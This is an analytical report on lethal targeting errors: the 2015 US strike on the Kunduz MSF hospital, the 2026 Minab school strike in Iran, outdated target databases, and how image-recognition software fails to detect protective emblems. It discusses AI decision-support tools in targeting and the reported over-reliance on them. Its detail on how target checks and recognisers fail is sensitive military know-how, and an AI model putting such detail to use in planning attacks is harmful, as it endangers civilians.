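Campbell said that the headquarters had access to the no-strike list and already knew the hospital's coordinates. He blamed the confusion partly on the loss of video and data from the aircraft and partly on the belief that troops on the ground were under attack. The staff at Bagram thus had both the aim point and the list but failed to check one against the other. The coordinates alone did not show that the building was a hospital, so someone had to look them up and warn the crew within about a minute.

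The usual short explanation, that the crew did not have the no-strike list, is therefore incomplete. Because the crew had no copy, the check at Bagram was more important, as it was the last chance to compare the target with the list before the attack.

### Calls from the hospital

MSF began calling for help about 11 minutes after the first shells. Its phone log includes these contacts:

| Time (a.m.) | Contact |
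|---|---|
| 2:19 | MSF in Kabul tells Resolute Support that an airstrike has hit the hospital |
| 2:20 | MSF in Kabul calls the ICRC |
| 2:32 | MSF in Kabul calls the UN's civil-military liaison; MSF in New York calls a Pentagon contact in Washington |
| 2:45 | The UN liaison replies that the information has gone through "several channels" |
| 2:47 | MSF tells Resolute Support that one staff member is dead and many are missing |
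| 2:50 | MSF informs the Afghan interior ministry, where an official promises to contact ground forces |
| 2:52 | A Resolute Support contact apologises and still does not know what happened |
| 2:56 | MSF insists to Resolute Support that the strikes stop |
| 2:59 | The Resolute Support contact promises to do his or her best |
| 3:13 | MSF in Kabul tells the UN liaison that the firing has stopped |
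| 3:14 | MSF in New York calls the Pentagon contact again about continuing strikes |

The attack ended at about 2:38 on the American timeline, half an hour after it began and 19 minutes after the first call. U.S. Central Command attributes the delay to uncertainty about who was firing at the hospital. Messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground understood that the gunship was hitting the wrong building and stopped it. The investigators judged that several U.S. personnel responded inadequately during this period.

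An earlier account by Campbell, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Human error led to strike on Doctors Without Borders hospital, general says*, instead has the information reaching the gunship's crew at 2:37, when the strike was already over. If that is right, the calls may not have shortened the attack.

MSF's staff remember the attack lasting an hour, or in some accounts an hour and a quarter. The phone log cannot settle how long it lasted, because it records when people in Kabul and New York learned of events rather than when they happened. In its last two entries, New York was still calling about continuing strikes a minute after Kabul had reported that they were over. But the log does show that, even by the American timeline, MSF's contact at Resolute Support did not know what had happened for at least 14 minutes after the last shell.

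A faster telephone chain could have saved some of the people who died, but probably not those in the intensive care unit. According to MSF, the first strikes killed staff caring for patients there, before anyone could have called.

### Deaths, discipline and changes in procedure

The US investigation counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, including 14 of its staff (MSF 2016). The US military relied mainly on MSF for its figures and did not verify them independently, but its generals now also use the figure of 42.

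In U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), Campbell conceded that his forces had not met their own standards. The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant punishment. Campbell handled 12 of the cases and referred five to Votel, who then led US Special Operations Command. One officer, whom Campbell had removed from command and ordered out of Afghanistan, was in both groups. The Washington Times (2016) reported that six people were sent to counselling and seven received letters. Boards also reviewed the flight certification of three aircrew members. Nobody faced a court martial (PBS, *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*, 2016), though a reprimand can end an officer's career.

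The military also changed its procedures. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), more than 9,000 personnel received extra training on the rules of engagement and on who may authorise an attack. Staff verified the coordinates of MSF's hospital and similar facilities in Afghanistan and began loading the no-strike database into aircraft systems before take-off. MSF's leaders received direct contact details for the US command centre. The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

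### The dispute over a war crime

The military accepts Campbell's conclusion that some of its personnel violated both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The American Society of International Law's account of the investigation quotes a finding that the hospital "should have been presumed to be a civilian compound" because neither the aircrew nor the ground force had identified it as a lawful target. The investigators thus relied on a presumption of civilian status, although the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that same year that the law contained no such presumption.

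The military did not call the attack a war crime, because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts", meaning deliberate attacks on civilians or protected objects. The crew meant to destroy the building but thought it was a Taliban position. On the military's reading, even a careless mistake about what the building was rules out a war crime.

The word "typically" leaves some room for argument. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, much would depend on how seriously the crew took the sensor operator's warning and why they kept to the description after the targeting system had shown a different building. An investigator who requires proof that the crew knew the building was a hospital can end the inquiry much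 earlier. The published facts show carelessness, but recklessness depends on what each person understood at the time, which an outsider cannot establish from a summary.

MSF rejects the military's conclusion. Meinie Nicolai, the president of its Belgian section, said in a statement quoted by KPBS that the military had in effect admitted to "an uncontrolled military operation in a densely populated urban area". She found it incomprehensible that nobody had called off the attack. MSF also considered the punishments too light for the destruction and feared that they would deter nobody.

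On 7 October 2015, four days after the attack, MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under Additional Protocol I. The commission offered its services, but MSF wrote when it published its review that neither the United States nor Afghanistan had consented. The Pentagon confirmed in April 2016 that there would be no independent investigation.

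The military brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to give the inquiry some distance from the events. But the strike took place under Campbell's command, and he ordered the investigation, approved its report and disciplined most of those involved. MSF's objection is therefore reasonable even if every finding is correct. The findings are unflattering to the military, which makes a cover-up of the main sequence of events less likely. An independent body could still have tested how long the attack lasted and what the crew believed, the two points that matter most to the dispute.

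### What an automatic coordinate match would have caught

MSF had taken the hospital's coordinates directly in front of the main building, which the crew attacked. If the no-strike list stored that point, a program that checked the gunship's aim point against the list just before 2:08 would almost certainly have found the hospital, even with a search radius of 100 metres.

The result depends on which coordinates the program checks. The strike request contained the correct coordinates of the Taliban building, so a check of the request with the same radius would correctly have found nothing. Only a check of the point where the crew was aiming would have revealed the error. A program that checks each target only at nomination would therefore have cleared this attack.

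A larger radius would have made the warning less informative. The hospital was only about 400 metres from the intended target, so with a 500-metre radius the program would have reported it whichever building the crew aimed at. Staff who expected a hospital near the target could then have read the warning as a reminder about collateral damage. To catch the error, the program would have needed to distinguish a listed site under the aim point from one nearby.

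The match could have run on the aircraft or at the Bagram headquarters. On the aircraft, a program would have needed a connection to the fire-control system, which holds the aim point, and a copy of the list loaded before the hurried take-off. If it had fetched the list by satellite, it would have failed along with the radio. The headquarters had the list and received the aim point by message, so a program there could have read the coordinates from the message. It would also have needed a way to reach the crew in less than a minute, or a rule that they hold fire until Bagram replied. The crew's message reached the headquarters, so at least one link was working.

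The military now preloads the database, so crews no longer depend on radio contact to check it. But U.S. Central Command does not mention an automatic comparison between the database and the aim point, and a crew that is sure of its target may see no reason to consult it.

Software could have flagged that the aim point was about 400 metres from the requested coordinates, a simpler check that did not require the no-strike list. Early on, the crew would have learned little from this alert, because they already knew their system was pointing at a field and had reason to distrust it. Once the gunship was back in its original orbit and the system showed the right building, the same alert would have been strong evidence that they were targeting the wrong one.

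Neither comparison would have repaired the radio, given the ground commander the authority he lacked or settled the argument over the description. Checking the aim point against the no-strike list also would not have flagged the error if the crew had picked an unlisted house instead of the hospital, although comparing the aim point with the requested location could still have exposed it.

After 2:19, a search in the opposite direction would have been more useful, because the military had a report that a named hospital was under attack and needed to know who was attacking it. Software could have taken the hospital's coordinates from the no-strike list and looked for any aircraft that had reported a target there. Bagram had received such a report 12 minutes earlier. The search would have worked only if MSF's call to Resolute Support and the gunship's message to Bagram had reached the same system.

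## How unlinked and outdated records put the Minab school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school beside a naval base in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had chosen, but the data behind the strike still described the school as a military site, according to officials briefed on the military's investigation. In Kunduz, by contrast, the hospital's record was correct, but the crew aimed at the wrong building.

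An automatic check against the no-strike list could have caught the error at Kunduz, but it would probably have missed the one at Minab, because a school with a military function code is not on the list.

### Four data-fusion errors

Software that merges records and sensor reports can work as designed and still produce a false picture. The simplest cause is an outdated record. For example, an analyst correctly records a building as a naval store, but nobody updates the entry when the navy moves out and a school moves in. The coordinates still match a building of the right shape, so a quick look at a map gives no reason to doubt the entry.

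Even if somebody notices the change, the correction may not reach the target database. Intelligence staff write notes in many different tools, and a note in one of them gets there only if the tool and the database are linked or someone copies it across. Otherwise, the agency has both descriptions on file, and planners work from the outdated one.

Copying an old entry into other documents can make it look independently confirmed. If a map, a contingency plan and an intelligence summary all draw on the entry, a planner who consults them will find that they agree, but only because all three repeat a single observation.

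Staff or software may also treat two adjacent sites as one. A database often gives a whole base a single identification number, which may still cover a corner of the base after that corner has been walled off. The base is a lawful target and the coordinates are accurate, but an aim point in that corner is now on the neighbour's side of the wall.

### How copying and ageing change the odds

A short calculation shows how much false confidence copying can create. All the rates in it, and in the ageing example below, are invented.

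Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a building is military, a probability of 20 per cent. Three reports then describe it as military, and each is five times as likely to appear if the building is military as if it is civilian. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 5, giving 1/4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 31.25 to 1, a probability of 31.25/32.25, or about 97 per cent. If all three copy one record, the analyst should multiply by 5 only once, giving 1/4 × 5 = 1.25 to 1, a probability of 1.25/2.25, or about 56 per cent.

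Copies also make it harder for a later correction to prevail. If another analyst now reports a playground and a school entrance, and such a report is 20 times as likely for a civilian building as for a military one, it divides the odds that the building is military by 20.

| Evidence | Odds that the building is military | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Three independent reports | 31.25 to 1 | 97% |
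| Three copies of one record, counted once | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Three copies wrongly counted as three reports, then the correction | 1.56 to 1 | 61% |
| Three copies counted once, then the correction | 0.06 to 1 | 6% |

After the correction, the building is almost certain to be civilian if the copies are counted properly, but it still looks more likely to be military than not if they are counted three times. Real reports often fall between these extremes. For example, an analyst may examine a new photograph with the old label already in view.

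Ageing introduces errors more slowly. If 1 per cent of sites change use each year and none change back, the share of records still correct after ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent. About 96 of every 1,000 records would then be wrong, rising to about 182 after 20 years. Some of these errors would be harmless for this purpose, such as when a barracks has become an army depot. The errors are also easy to miss. An inspector who checked ten of the ten-year-old records at random would have more than a one in three chance of finding no errors.

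### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had supplied the target, believing the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times (2026) attributes the mistake to outdated maps and poor tradecraft, and reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

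George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that year why later checks had not caught the mistake. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still listed its old address, so a search for protected sites around the new building could not find it. Reviewers then checked the target's entry against information from the original nomination, so the two matched. Tenet called database maintenance "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and said it had suffered because the workforce was spread thin.

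### From naval building to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's political system. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post analysis reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the wall between them to 2015 and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

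Other changes were just as visible from above. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building had gone and that the site had three public entrances, a sports field marked on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink. An image from December 2025 appears to show many people playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's reporting. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened.

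The school still had ties to the Guard. AP (2026), in a reconstruction of the attack, describes it as one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the Guard and other state institutions, although local children attended too. AP also reports that the school was inside the same outer compound as the base, with a fence between them. A building does not become a military objective because of who its pupils' parents are or what is next to it, so none of this made the school a lawful target.

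Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Analysts therefore did not need secret sources to find it.

### The 2019 note

At least one analyst seems to have noticed changes at the site. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story that the Los Angeles Times also carried, that an analyst had recorded them in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of that story, the analyst used a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the people who develop targets did not know.

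The official database, the MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is replacing it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the project is years late. Investigators found that at least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to the MIDB. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. A DIA spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough work of the assigned analysts but did not address the flaws directly.

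It is unclear who should have corrected the entry. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency in this case was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. The DIA's top priorities had been Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, not Iran's navy. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that specialists designate a building years in advance, under several layers of oversight, but may not look at it again until someone considers a strike.

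The base and the school may also have shared a record. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the essayist dolos guesses that one encyclopedia number covered the whole facility and that an old war plan included an aim point on what later became the school. That would be a clear example of treating two adjacent sites as one. People who spoke to the Post described the target differently. One said the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether officials had confused it with the school.

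The Decoder reports, citing The New York Times, that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area already existed. Planners would then have had an image of a school that was labeled as something else. The image would also have been far older than the 90-day limit for collateral damage estimates.

### Warnings before the war

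The databases did show that the entry was old. On 7 July 2026 CNN reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that both the MIDB and MARS indicated that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen later reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

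Senior Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly in the final stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts therefore updated the high-priority targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, because these posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war started, many lower-priority entries, including the school's, had still not been updated, and some relied on ten-year-old information.

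This order of work was reasonable for deciding which targets to refresh first, but it does not explain why commanders approved the targets that nobody had refreshed. A fixed naval building would still have been there a week later, and 25 senators noted in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that the administration had been planning the war for weeks.

Formal vetting of the intelligence behind the target could also have exposed the mistake, but US doctrine makes this step optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a war. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who set up Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting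 as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill posts.

The scale of the opening attack made every such check harder. By most accounts US forces had more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, although some reports describe these as targets struck and others as options that software produced. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, for instance, refers to more than 1,000 "strike options". The time left to review each target is a separate problem, but a longer list also contains more errors at any given error rate. If all 1,000 entries had been ten years old, the invented rate above would have put about 95 wrong descriptions on the first day's list.

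### 28 February 2026

Saturday is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., staff at the Minab school decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close.

The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but this may refer to the first explosions in the area. A teacher who survived remembered the first missile hitting the school steps at around 11:16 and another less than a minute later. A father whose two sons died in the attack told the Post that he had arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting for them at the door when it began. A Red Crescent doctor said that a teacher and the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that part of the building.

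Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry spoke of three. Satellite images suggest that the school was itself an aim point and was not hit by a stray missile. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh directly on the school. Verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. US ships fire them from far away, so there was no crew overhead that might have noticed children in the yard.

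The published death tolls differ:

| Source | Dead | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 children and 34 adults identified by name |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus |
| Iranian state media, as reported by AP | 168 | Total only |
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
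| Iranian officials, as reported by The New York Times | At least 175 | Most of them children |

The prosecutor presented 156 as a correction of the earlier total of 168. CNN's figure of 168 children may therefore be a total that already included adults, and someone may then have added the 14 adults a second time. Airwars compiled its own list from dozens of sources, and its count was within one of the prosecutor's, so a toll of 156 or 157 is the best supported. Airwars's upper figure includes a victim known only by profession, who may already be on the list by name.

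### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress directed it to create in late 2022, might have helped, because part of its work was to update the no-strike lists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the office, and that work stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing followed naturally from these cuts and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

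Bryant's account is valuable because he spoke under his own name and had worked on the problem, but it also suggests that the cuts explain only part of the failure. He said the lists were already well known to be out of date when he worked there, and the error in Minab is older still. The building changed use by about 2016, and the unlinked note dates from 2019, three years before Congress asked for the office. The cuts removed people who might have found the false entry, but they did not create it, and nobody has shown that the office would have reached Minab before the war.

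### The investigation

Within a week, military analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and what it achieved, and their findings indicated that the US had probably hit the school. President Donald Trump at first publicly blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, in which the "target coding" labelled the school as military.

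A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and submitted findings in April, which Central Command then kept for further examination. Nobody ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace that stage, since agencies involved in the strike should not examine themselves. That is a fair reason to keep the DIA from judging the case, but a weaker one for going without its analysis, which the investigators could have used as evidence. Only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders still striking Iran could have learned from them.

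In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission considered the school clearly identifiable and the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department dismissed the report as not credible. The legal argument depends on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which Human Rights Watch (2026) cited in March. An old entry may explain why planners believed the building was military, but if commanders saw a warning that the entry needed checking, it is much harder to argue that they met this duty.

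Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the investigation's report until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed the story. There was still no sign of publication in early December. The government has not formally accepted responsibility, though Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible".

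Without the report, the public case is strong on what happened at the school and much weaker on what happened inside the military.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a working school, separate from the base | Satellite images, witnesses and named victims |
| US missiles hit it | Satellite images, video of a Tomahawk hitting the base, and anonymous US officials |
| DIA data labelled it as military | Anonymous people briefed on the investigation, in several news organisations' own reporting |
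| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Bloomberg's anonymous sources and an anonymous US official who spoke to AP |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | CNN's three anonymous sources |
| Investigators found over-reliance on AI | Bloomberg's account of the unpublished report |

The number of articles repeating a claim is a poor guide to how well it is supported. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Yuan's summary both repeat CNN's story about the warnings. The senators' letter also relies on press reports and adds "if accurate". Counting all of these as separate confirmation would be the copying error from the calculation above. The claim that DIA data was mislabelled is better supported, because The New York Times, the Post and CNN each spoke to people with knowledge of the strike, although some of them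 may be the same people.

### The dispute over AI's part

In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed people. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data software caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that they saw a common human error. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, agreed and said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The base was a fixed target of the kind planners select years ahead, whereas the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Post they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

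Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare old and new images or search the web for a school. It probably could have done so here, but the military already had advanced software, and the information still did not reach the target record. A program will search for contrary evidence only if someone has connected it to the right sources and set it up to check them.

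By October the emphasis had changed. According to Bloomberg, the finished investigation cites flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. This is compatible with the earlier account, because staff can rely too much on software that accurately displays a human's mistake. The Post reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. If Maven took the school from the DIA's records, the false description was already there, but Maven may have made a neglected entry more prominent and ranked it among the targets.

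Bloomberg's reports of June and September also say that Maven was expected to flag stale data. Staff who expected this could have assumed that an unflagged entry was current. That is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which commanders went ahead despite warnings. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the databases but not in Maven, or the people who saw them were not the people relying on the software. The remedy depends on whether alerts were missing, which is a fault in the system, or ignored, which is a failure of command.

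Palantir declined to comment when the Post asked about the strike in March. *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls* reports that Louis Mosley, who runs the company's British business, later told the BBC that the rules on who makes which decision are a matter for military customers. He was speaking generally about responsibility, months before the investigators' reported finding came to light. His answer doesn't address what a supplier controls, such as how prominently the screen shows a record's age.

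Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude did within Maven conflict more directly. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot was apparently not decisive in selecting the target. Anthropic, which was then suing the administration over restrictions on its business with the government, declined to comment to the Post.

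Some of this disagreement may come from loose wording. If Claude summarises a file, Maven ranks the site and an officer accepts it, a journalist can reasonably write that Claude "helped" select the target, and an official can reasonably deny that Claude created one. The figure of 1,000 probably refers to Maven as a whole, since the Post attributes the suggestions and coordinates to Maven. No published evidence shows that Claude processed the school's file.

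The military's own records may not show what the software contributed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that a military spokesperson, asked in March about a different strike, said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. The Minab investigators could at least interview the people involved. To determine the software's role, they would also need to establish whether the school came from an old war plan or a Maven suggestion, which record supplied its description, and whether the officer who approved the target saw the warning about the record's age.

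## Recognising emblems and civilian use in images

The wall, play area and separate entrances of the Minab school were visible in satellite images for years while the database still described the building as military. Software that recognises objects in images could in principle find such a site even if its record is wrong. It can also follow an ambulance or an aid convoy, which a list of fixed coordinates cannot do. But it can recognise a site only if the sensor captures something that sets the site apart and developers have trained the software to recognise that feature.

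### From pixels to a scored label

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as numbers for brightness or colour. To train a recogniser, developers collect thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them with names such as "truck", "tent" or "red cross". The program passes the pixel values through layers of adjustable filters and produces its own boxes and labels, which at first are mostly wrong. A formula called the loss function measures how far these are from the human ones. The training procedure then adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times.

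Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, first proposes boxes in a new image that seem to contain an object, then gives each box a raw score for every label it has learned. A standard formula converts each box's raw scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In this invented example, the box contains an ambulance seen from above:

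| Label | Raw score | Percentage | Percentage if the program has no "ambulance" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 2 | 67% | 88% |
| Ambulance | 1 | 24% | Not available |
| Background | 0 | 9% | 12% |

Without the "ambulance" label, the program is much more confident that the same image shows a military truck. (In practice, training without that label would also change the raw scores.) The percentages must add up to 100, so the program divides them among the labels it knows even when the object is unfamiliar. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, point out that such software classifies an object only if it is in the system's digital library.

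Designers also choose a confidence threshold below which the screen does not show a label. At 50 per cent, the user in this example sees only "military truck". At 20 per cent, the user also sees "ambulance", but will get more false alarms in other cases.

### How many pixels an emblem fills

Good commercial satellite images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel. At that resolution, a red cross 3 metres wide is 10 pixels across, which may be enough to make out its shape. At 3 metres per pixel, it is one pixel across, and a single reddish pixel could also be a car or a patch of roof tiles.

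The arms of the cross are thinner still. The table compares a 3-metre cross, whose arms are assumed to be 90 centimetres thick, to two crosses that the ICRC used in visibility tests in 1989 and 1990. *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990) gives the dimensions of the ICRC crosses.

| Red cross | Width at 30 cm per pixel | Arm thickness at 30 cm per pixel | Width at 3 m per pixel |
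|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 m wide, on a 10 m flag | 24 pixels | 7 pixels | 2.4 pixels |
| 3 m wide | 10 pixels | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 0.8 m wide, on a 1 m board | 2.7 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 0.3 pixels |

These figures assume a camera directly overhead. From an aircraft 20 degrees above the horizon, a cross lying flat on a roof appears shortened in one direction to about a third of its length (sin 20° ≈ 0.34). The 10-pixel cross then measures 10 by 3.4 pixels, and a little dirt or a fold in the flag can hide what is left of its shape.

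A drone flies much closer than a satellite and can zoom in. From 5 kilometres away, a camera with a one-degree field of view covers about 87 metres of ground from side to side. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 4.5 centimetres, and a logo one metre wide spans about 22 pixels. By day, this should be enough to show a marking on a car roof. At night, the type of sensor matters more than the number of pixels.

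Markings matter most on types of vehicle that armies use for both fighting and medical work. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, that differ mainly in a few small emblems. It also describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for its own targets and attacks any object that meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. A painted cross would hardly affect any of them. The shell is an autonomous weapon, but decision-support software that relies on similar measurements would also have difficulty recognising the emblem.

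### The ICRC's visibility tests

In tests the ICRC carried out with the Swiss armed forces in 1989 and 1990, people looked at emblems of different sizes from the air and the ground. The tests did not use recognition software, but the results show what information reaches the eye or the sensor.

| Method and conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Naked eye from the air, fair weather with light haze | A 10 m flag was no longer visible at 5,000 m, and a 5 m flag no longer recognisable at 3,000 m. A 3 m red crescent was barely discernible at 2,000 m. A 1 m emblem on an ambulance was invisible even at 1,000 m. |
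| Naked eye from the ground, overcast day | Emblems more than 1 m wide were recognisable at 400 m. Armbands, tabards and helmets were recognisable with certainty only at 100 m. |
| Naked eye from the ground, dusk | 1 m boards were recognisable at up to 500 m. |
| Image intensifier, dark and rainy night | Most 1 m boards were recognisable at up to 200 m. |
| Thermal camera, night | No cross on any board was recognisable, even at 50 m. |

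The first row describes good weather that, according to Cauderay, occurs on only about 20 per cent of days. He also found the red crescent much harder to recognise than a red cross of the same size. If a recogniser has the same difficulty, hospitals in countries that use the crescent will get less protection, and an average score for all emblems could hide the difference.

An image intensifier amplifies faint light, so it can show a painted emblem at night. At 50 metres, the crosses painted on one ambulance were clear through an intensifier, but a fluorescent red cross sticker on another was invisible. Staff who choose a sticker because it is bright by day may therefore make the ambulance harder to recognise at night.

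A thermal camera records heat instead of colour. Loye (1997) explains in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* that red paint and its white background normally have the same temperature, so the cross does not stand out. Testers tried warming the marked boards with car headlights, but this only produced a brighter spot. On vehicles, engine heat obscured the crosses. Neither a sharper thermal camera nor training the recogniser on more colour photographs solves this problem, because the sensor has not recorded the emblem.

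Special adhesive tape can make emblems easier to see with a thermal camera because it reflects much more heat radiation than ordinary paint. It works best when angled towards the sky, which usually looks cold to the camera. In November 1995 the ICRC put four flags with taped crosses, from 2 to 10 metres wide, on a roof, and a Swiss aircraft filmed them by day and night. The results were encouraging, although larger crosses worked better and a film of dew made them fainter. In an earlier test at sea, the crosses on a lifeboat were difficult to identify because of rain, cloud and their small size. Loye concluded that medical sites and vehicles needed the tape wherever armed forces used thermal cameras. Many armed forces use them, so a hospital that relies on paint is poorly marked at night.

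### What the training data may leave out

Even a clear image of an emblem is of little use to software that has not learned to recognise it. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article in Just Security, argues that developers train military targeting systems mainly to detect signs of a threat. Much of the available data comes from the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine and shows combat and lawful targets. According to the article, protected emblems and aid organisations' logos appear to be absent from the training sets or treated as background noise.

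The second possibility can be worse than the first. If a training image shows a truck with a red cross but its labellers marked only the truck, the loss goes up each time the program draws a box around the cross. The program therefore learns to treat the emblem as background.

The article's best-supported claim is that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, because this rests on published policy. The claim about the training sets is an inference, as the word "appear" indicates, and the article does not show the contents of any military data set. Its conclusion that the Pentagon's tests do not cover emblems depends partly on that inference, and a developer may have included emblems without any rule requiring it.

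The article is more speculative about two attacks on civilian cars, in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023. People had been loading water jugs before both attacks. The authors see a "very real possibility" that software matched the scene to a pattern for car bombs, but they admit that outsiders cannot know how the militaries selected the targets. A person watching the video could have made the same mistake.

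Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, suggests that if fighters misuse one ambulance, a system might learn to treat all ambulances as lawful targets. Her example is hypothetical, but plausible if most ambulances in a data set are there because fighters used them. Adding pictures of ambulances therefore helps only if enough of them show ordinary medical work.

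Recognisers can also fail on familiar objects that look slightly different. A poster by the Australian university UNSW (2023) reports that vision software fails in some cases when soldiers paint their weapons in unusual colours. Protected vehicles vary at least as much. An ambulance may be white, green or covered in dust, and a charity may rent whatever cars are available.

### Published recognition rates

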